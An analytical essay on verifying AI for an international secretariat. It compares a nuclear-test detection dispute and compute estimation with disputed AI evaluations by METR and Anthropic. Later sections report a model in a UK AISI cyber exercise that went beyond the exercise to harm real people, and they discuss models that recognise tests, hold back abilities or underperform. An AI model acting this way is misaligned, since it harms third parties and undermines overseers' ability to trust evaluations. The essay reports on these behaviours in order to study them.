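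The statement of 6 February also went further than the organisation's routine products. The organisation routinely screens events one at a time, and its 2009 cut-off would have excluded an event of magnitude 2.75. But Floyd made a claim about everything the network had recorded that day, and he made it in the organisation's name. If a government had requested expert help under paragraph 20(c), the answer would have belonged to that government, but here journalists asked the question.

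Floyd has a reasonable defence. The treaty doesn't forbid its chief official to describe what the network found, and the organisation had characterised events before, as when it told members that North Korea's 2016 explosion was certainly man-made. Silence would also have had a drawback, because the United States was making claims about what one of his stations had recorded. But the statement of 17 February shows that he could have answered without characterising anything.

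The organisation's formal products, meanwhile, contained no verdict. Kitov finds that its reviewed bulletin lists a single event for that day in the region around Lop Nur, at 10:38, with a magnitude of 3.87. The bulletin has no entry for the two signals at 9:18, which isn't suspicious because in that part of the world it is complete only down to a magnitude of about 4.0. Kitov searched three days of recordings with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of known past events, and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed them, and many of the 30 probably came from mining and other industry.

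### How a non-detection became an exoneration

Others besides Li Song read the statement of 6 February as clearing China. Antiwar.com ran the headline *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim of Chinese Test*. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, wrote that the American charge clashed with the findings of the world's central technical authority on detecting nuclear tests.

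Specialists made a similar mistake. Rodgers and Bermudez, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared satellite images of one part of Lop Nur from before and after the alleged test and saw no significant change. They also searched earthquake databases and found no seismic events at the site. They quoted Floyd's 6 February statement "to further confirm this point", but he had not said there were no seismic events.

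How much a failure to identify a test should count depends on how often the network would miss one. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that China did and did not carry out a test, and that the network would fail to identify 95 out of 100 tests of the alleged kind. After learning that it identified nothing, the reader should lower the probability of a test only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

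If the network missed only 10 tests out of 100, the same calculation would give 0.09, and the lack of a detection would be strong evidence that no test took place. The percentages are invented, but the alleged test was much closer to the 95 per cent case. Floyd gave readers part of what they needed to see this when he named the 500-tonne threshold in the same statement. Li Song left the threshold out of his rebuttal, though Antiwar.com quoted it, as did Rodgers and Bermudez.

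The correction had less effect. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that China continued to deny the charge without commenting on the two events. They also expected that the non-aligned states would certainly not criticise China on the basis of American claims. Yeaw had acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust his government's assessment. When an international body leaves the judgement to states, third countries may decide whom to believe based on their alliances.

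An AI monitoring body would face the same kind of question whenever one state accused another of a secret training run. "We have no record of such a run" would be true but dangerous unless the secretariat also stated the smallest run it could detect.

### Two older disputes over agreed data

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, seismic stations recorded two small events near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that critics of the 2026 accusation recalled how the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test. American officials had seen activity at the test site that summer, which made a test seem plausible. But the signals came from beneath the Kara Sea, well away from the test tunnels, and by November the agency had accepted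 that the event was not nuclear. Seismologists outside government helped correct the mistake because they had their own recordings. At Lop Nur in 2026, the construction work and the seismic signal again looked suspicious, but outsiders had much less data to check.

The Cold War argument over Soviet nuclear tests was about their size. According to SWP, a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons didn't enter into force until 1990 because of mutual distrust and allegations of cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about 300 more tests in the meantime. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* says the treaty was stuck in the US Senate under Reagan because of arguments over Soviet cheating.

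Seismologists could measure the magnitude of a Soviet test from abroad, and they broadly agreed on the results. To get the yield, they needed a formula of this kind, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

mb = a + b × log Y

The constants a and b depend on the rock. The ground beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the ground beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion produced a higher magnitude than an American one of the same size. Suppose b is 0.8 and the difference between the sites adds 0.4 to the magnitude. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.8), or about 3.2. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would then appear to be a violation of roughly 470 kilotons.

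American officials who believed that the Soviet Union was cheating and scientists who doubted it could therefore start from the same magnitude and reach opposite conclusions. The two governments made progress in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with instruments close to the blast, which gave them a yield to compare with the magnitude recorded far away. An AI secretariat that published only each model's training compute would leave governments with a similar problem. They would still need a way to convert compute into capabilities, and developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

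## What can data on chips, power and training runs show about an AI system?

A secretariat that starts from a physical reading, such as a data centre's electricity use, must work out how many chips the power could run, how many operations they performed, and how many of those operations went into one model. Only then can it estimate the model's capability from its training compute, the step that resembles the old dispute over Soviet yields. The electricity reading includes none of the other numbers needed for these conversions.

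### From a power reading to a training run

Take an invented site that draws 150 megawatts for 90 days.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | Each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment | About 107,000 chips |
| Chips to operations | Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second | 8.3 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed |
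| Full speed to real speed | The chips reach 20 to 50 per cent of full speed, because they often wait for data | 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Whole site to one run | One training run took 30 to 100 per cent of the site's work | 5 × 10²⁵ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which falls inside the final range, so the secretariat could not say whether the developer had crossed it. The whole range lies above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, so a European regulator could act on the same estimate, provided the site was training a model.

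The top of the range is about eight times the bottom. All of that spread comes from uncertainty about how people used the site, since the example treats the meter reading and the chips as exactly known. If the operator proved that a single run had used the whole site, the range would shrink to between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁶, entirely above the Californian limit. A log of which jobs ran on which chips would therefore be more useful to the secretariat than a better meter.

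The hardware figures are also less reliable than they look. They are round numbers for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip rated at 700 watts. The research group Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which gives 1.75 kilowatts. The speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second is roughly the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

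Newer chips change the result more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at one Google site in Nebraska can draw 237 megawatts and has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects power to grow by two thirds, to 395 megawatts, and computing capacity to grow more than fourfold, to the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. The next table reruns the 150-megawatt case with each set of figures. The Omaha rows add a fifth to the power for cooling and other losses, which is Epoch's default for Google.

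| Hardware | Site power per H100 or equivalent | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|
| The example's round figures | 1.4 kW | 5 × 10²⁵ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s, with Epoch's figures | 1.75 kW | 7.9 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Omaha's chips in 2026 | 1.43 kW | 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Omaha's expected chips in 2028 | 0.52 kW | 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

With today's hardware, the estimates still fall on both sides of the 10²⁶ limit, though only just. With 2028 chips, the same electricity use would put the run above the limit under every assumption. A secretariat that had power readings but no record of chip types could not tell which case applied.

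The body might not have meter readings either. Epoch works largely from satellite pictures, counting the fans on the cooling units outside a building and estimating how much heat they can remove. Epoch reckons that four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, almost the size of the invented one, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. A mistake about the type of cooling can throw the estimate far off. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, one such mistake led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch's analysts recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. Pictures also show only how much power a site could draw, not how much it did draw, as a meter would. And Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity,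 with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

The weakest assumption is the last one, that one run took at least 30 per cent of the site. Media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and less for final training runs or for serving users. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) instead cites a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts use. The two reports describe different things and are hard to reconcile, but either would make 30 per cent a high minimum for an ordinary site. The true share could be zero if the site is used only to answer customers' requests. The estimate can also be too low. In Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says that the company had to train that model across several clusters of chips because no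 single one was large enough, so a reading from one of those sites would have understated the run.

Regulators currently avoid this chain by asking the developer how much compute it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical way to verify it. Power data could provide a partial check. If the operator of the invented site declared a run of 10²⁵ operations, the secretariat would have good reason to ask what the rest of the electricity was used for. But a declaration of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the Californian limit, would fit the power reading just as well as an honest one of 3 × 10²⁶.

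### Why an exact total would not settle capability

Governments would not know what a model could do even if the operator opened its records and everyone agreed that the training run took exactly 10²⁶ operations. This is because developers can get very different results from the same amount of computation.

The main reason is software progress, the yearly fall in the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated it at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train a year ago, a developer could match it today with 5 × 10²⁵ operations at the lower rate, 10²⁵ at the central rate and 2 × 10²⁴ at the upper rate. The uncertainty about one year of software progress is thus about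 three times as wide as the uncertainty in the whole physical chain from power meter to training run.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ even more, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year, but one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models, not training them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. It finds that the compute later developers need to match a level someone has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold each year. Analysts have few data points because companies often keep training compute secret and models quickly become too capable for the tests that could show a long trend.

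A single conversion rate for each year might not exist. An earlier analysis estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time and could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as runs get larger. Epoch reports that in these experiments the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, so the figures for real models depend on a long extrapolation.

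A developer can also gain capability from someone else's training run through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) infers from patchy evidence that distillation may cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several times over, and by much more for narrow ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into a series of smaller models. One of these, with about a fifth of R1's active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses at any one time), scored 92.8 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3. On a set of hard science questions it scored 49.1 per cent, against R1's 71.5. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ both in how many abilities they have and in which ones.

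Distillation hides the relevant compute from anyone watching the data centre, because most of it was used earlier and perhaps in another country. The European Commission counts the larger model's training compute towards its distilled versions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works when one company made both models, but a developer that trains on a rival's answers probably doesn't know how much compute the rival used, and has reason not to mention the source. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on its Claude models' answers in this way.

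Developers also continue to train a model after the main run, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. They used to spend about a hundred times more compute on the main run than on everything after it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new techniques from around September 2024 let them cut the main run roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million afterwards could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. That is why Epoch thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better at tasks such as coding. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because spending on reinforcement learning was growing so fast that it would soon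 be comparable to spending on the main run. Anyone who had used training compute to rank the two models' abilities in August 2025 would probably have put them in the wrong order.

Finally, a user can get more capability from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the direction of the effect is not disputed. Training records cannot show it because it depends on how much computation the user devotes to running the model.

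### Compute thresholds as a first filter

Lawmakers still use compute because they can count nothing else before a model exists. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break these rules. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which ended when President Trump revoked the order in 2025. California's law uses the same number and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

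Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for regulating AI by compute. He concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use beforehand. A high compute limit also spares small companies, and the equipment is expensive, bulky and made by few firms. Belfield notes that one to three companies dominate many steps in the AI supply chain, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has six or more manufacturers. There is now evidence of significant improvements in both algorithms and training across scattered sites, which Belfield says would make his proposals "much less motivating".

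Critics say compute is too loosely linked to danger for legal rules to depend on it. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that the relationship is neither stable nor always in the same direction. Ansari also lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for a developer to reach frontier capability while staying under a compute limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model is in use. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, yet Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU limit. Epoch's estimate for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times higher.

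A fixed limit also catches more models every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU limit in 2025, partly to spare their own companies. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the existing limit and the Commission had not committed to changing it, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher limit would exclude models that no longer stand out, but it would also miss more of the models that matter, because software progress is making models below the limit more capable.

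Neither side's evidence supports dropping compute as a measure. Epoch concludes that compute is still the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can fully make up the difference. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Ansari, despite the criticism, would keep them to identify models that need a closer look. The EU already does this: developers whose models cross the compute threshold must notify officials, who then judge any model whose developer disputes the presumption. An international secretariat could apply the threshold without giving an opinion on any model, but judging disputed cases would require it to interpret evidence about capabilities, including test results.

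### Why a compute figure is harder to use than a seismic yield

Seismologists also work with wide ranges. The faint signal at Lop Nur was consistent with anything from no explosion to one of about 1,000 tonnes. However, their uncertainty is about rock, which doesn't change from year to year. After American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988, they could use the results to interpret later ones there. An AI developer could similarly disclose one model's compute and test results. But the relationship between the two may not hold for other developers, who use different methods and data, and on Epoch's central estimate it would be off by a factor of ten after a year.

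The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, so proving a violation doesn't require showing that the device was dangerous. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compare past arms control treaties with a possible AI treaty and argue that the inspector's question shifts from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous. They point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

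They nevertheless want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. In the 150-megawatt case, a trigger at 10²⁶ operations would lead to an inspection if it used the top of the range but not if it used the bottom. Someone would have to choose in advance which end to use, and the proposal leaves the calibration of triggers to later work. States could remove much of the difficulty by agreeing to ban, or to require notice of, any training run above a fixed number of operations. Like the test ban, the rule would then concern something that physical data bear on directly, so the secretariat could report on it without judging danger. The critics' objections would still apply to the rule that states had chosen, but not to the secretariat's reports.

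## Why do experts read the same AI test results differently?

Test results are more directly relevant than compute to what governments want to know about a model, but they also depend more on who produces them. Testers choose the tasks, decide how much help to give the model, mark its answers, compare them with what people can do, and decide what level of result should cause concern. Competent teams can differ on each of these choices.

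Suppose a model breaks into any given flawed program on one attempt in ten. A team that allows one attempt at each program will report a score of about 10 per cent, while a team that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65 per cent, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If governments have set 50 per cent as the threshold for concern, the two teams will report results on opposite sides of it for the same model, though both have measured correctly.

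### How each choice moves the result

In September 2026 the main scoreboards ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differently. Improvado, a marketing software company, found that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them tied at 53 points. LMArena's ranking for agents put Fable 5.1 first, though within the margin of error, and Epoch AI's index put Astra ahead. Each scoreboard uses its own mix of tasks.

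Tasks from real work could show a much wider gap between models. Suppose two models tie on an index of computer-marked questions, and a research institute then gives both of them some of its own past projects. Its staff mark the reports by hand, and one model does far better because it checks its first results and the other does not. The index would not have shown this, since questions with a single right answer rarely test whether a model checks its work. But the institute's tasks would all come from one employer, whose own staff judged the answers. A government worried about automated research would probably learn more from the hand-marked test, while one comparing many models would find the index more practical.

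How a model is run during a test can matter as much as the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a reasoning benchmark from the ARC Prize team. OpenAI ran it with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, but the older models on its launch chart had run under less favourable conditions. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, considers the adapter defensible because products such as ChatGPT normally preserve reasoning too, but it objects to the comparison. Someone who saw only the chart could not tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the adapter.

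The same AI output can pass or fail depending on how it is marked. METR (2025), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test case but very rarely passed manual review. AI models are cheaper markers than people, but they tend to favour their own output.

The comparison with people depends on which people take part. METR has run trials measuring how much faster software developers work when allowed to use AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trial was systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most enthusiastic AI users too, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. METR attributed these gaps mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

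Finally, someone has to decide how often a model must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about twelve hours at a 50 per cent success rate and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Whether a minister is told that the model can do a day's work therefore depends on the success rate required.

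### When governments tested the same models together

Government AI institutes have run joint exercises to find out how much such differences matter. Their network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its pilot that November, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and a tendency to invent facts that weren't in a supplied text. The results changed with seemingly minor differences in method and with the service that hosted the model. Hosts can run the same model at different numerical precision or with different default settings, so two teams may not be testing exactly the same system.

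In 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise with institutes from Europe, Asia, Africa, Australia and Canada. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages to test whether the safeguards of two models with public weights would hold against requests involving, for example, violent crime or breaches of privacy. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, but so did the reliability of the marking, because AI judges and human reviewers did not always agree. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more thorough testing of the instructions given to AI judges, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

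A third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The participants focused on problems of method and played down the models' scores because agent testing was still new. The three exercises are therefore better evidence of why institutes get different results than of how far apart the results typically are.

### How METR and Anthropic read the same data

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that AI caused the change, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

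In February 2026 Anthropic claimed, based partly on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests.

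In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but a secretariat that forwarded the public report would have given governments the impression that the threshold was further away than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that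 the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November, together with a much larger study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, but did not test unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate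 covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results.

The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The estimates vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
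| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Such assumptions matter more as models come close to solving every task in a benchmark, because the newest models' improvement can then be measured only on the few remaining tasks. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly reaching that point.

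METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also make the later progress look faster. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data on public models alone fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. That reading is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included. An outside body with access only to public models could therefore have analyzed the data correctly and still missed the change.

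METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but called this very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how well findings from tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work. METR had earlier found that code could pass every automatic test and still fail manual review, which gives some reason for that doubt.

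### The missing evidence

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to verify. METR could give the public its conclusions but not most of the evidence, whereas the test-ban organisation gives governments the evidence and lets them draw their own conclusions.

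Publishing everything might not have ended the argument. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. But more readers could have joined the discussion, and some might have spotted mistakes. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which gives readers another reason to see the data.

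On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the company's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before. In that report, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

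Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Under the policy's wording, "observe or expect", people can accept the same measurements and still reach different conclusions. Including expectations is cautious, since the company does not have to wait until the acceleration is beyond doubt. But an outside body could not check an expectation the way it would check a test score. If an international threshold had the same wording, the secretariat would have to rely on each company's forecast or make its own.

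### From faster models to faster researchers

Experts disagreed even more about how much AI had sped up individual researchers. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa reasoned that if each line was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research questioned whether an earlier staff survey showed a fourfold productivity gain, and asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. By October, Anthropic staff in informal polls put the speed-up at about twelvefold.

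METR treated the twelvefold figure as very loose evidence, but Cotra found it surprisingly close to an estimate from a simple economic model. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. AI assistance mainly speeds up work on algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because good ideas also get harder to find.

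Much depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, a threefold gain in algorithms would take a ninefold increase in labour. If labour had twice the weight of experiments, it would take about a fivefold increase. The benchmark data do not settle which weights are right.

Experts' prior beliefs also affected how they read the results. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the acceleration had been obvious and made only minor changes to his views. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the same report gave him much more reason to revise his views.

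### Agreeing on the risk for different reasons

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples it had withheld from the public version of its report.

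Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement with Anthropic may not last, because limited ability is no longer reassuring once models improve, whereas good safeguards might still work. A secretariat that recorded only the shared rating of "low" would omit this difference.

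### When a model detects the test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being tested. Repeating the same test would not show which is right, because either could explain good behaviour.

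Models could also react to the purpose of a task. A model trained to avoid certain kinds of work might do such a task badly without saying so, and testers who gave it only that task would not know it could do better.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may hold back its dangerous abilities or behave well only because it is being observed. Both make it look safer than it is, so collecting more results of the same kind doesn't cancel out the error.

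### How far shared methods narrow the spread

Many of the other differences are avoidable. If testers agree on a protocol, publish how many attempts, tools and hours they used for elicitation, and give ranges with their scores, readers can see when two results measure different things. In the invented hacking test, both teams would report 10 per cent for one attempt and 65 per cent for ten. Their only remaining disagreement would be about how many attempts a realistic attacker would make.

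There is some evidence that this works. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside human control. METR found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The joint government exercises identified causes of differing results that a protocol can address, such as hosting and marking instructions, but the institutes did not set out to measure how much of the difference a protocol removes.

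At Anthropic, access to the same internal data brought the estimates close together. The company's private estimate was just below two, and METR's benchmark figure was 1.9. Publishing the uncertainty made the comparison more honest, but the threshold of two is near the middle of the range, which runs from 1.1 to 2.9. Anyone applying a rule based on that threshold would still have to decide how much of the range must lie above it.

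Shared methods also have to keep up with the models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A common protocol also does little to solve the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, since every team that followed it could get the same falsely reassuring result. Even experts who agree on what a model can do may disagree about the danger, because the field has no consensus on how to model AI risk, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found.

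## Can anyone report AI risk without making value judgements?

What an AI model can do and how much harm will follow are separate questions. Shared methods and data can bring experts closer together on the first, as they did for METR and Anthropic. But forecasting studies suggest that people's disagreements about harm don't come only from disagreements about capabilities, and that distributing good data would therefore not settle both questions or make the secretariat's opinion unnecessary.

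### Forecasters who agreed about AI but not about the danger

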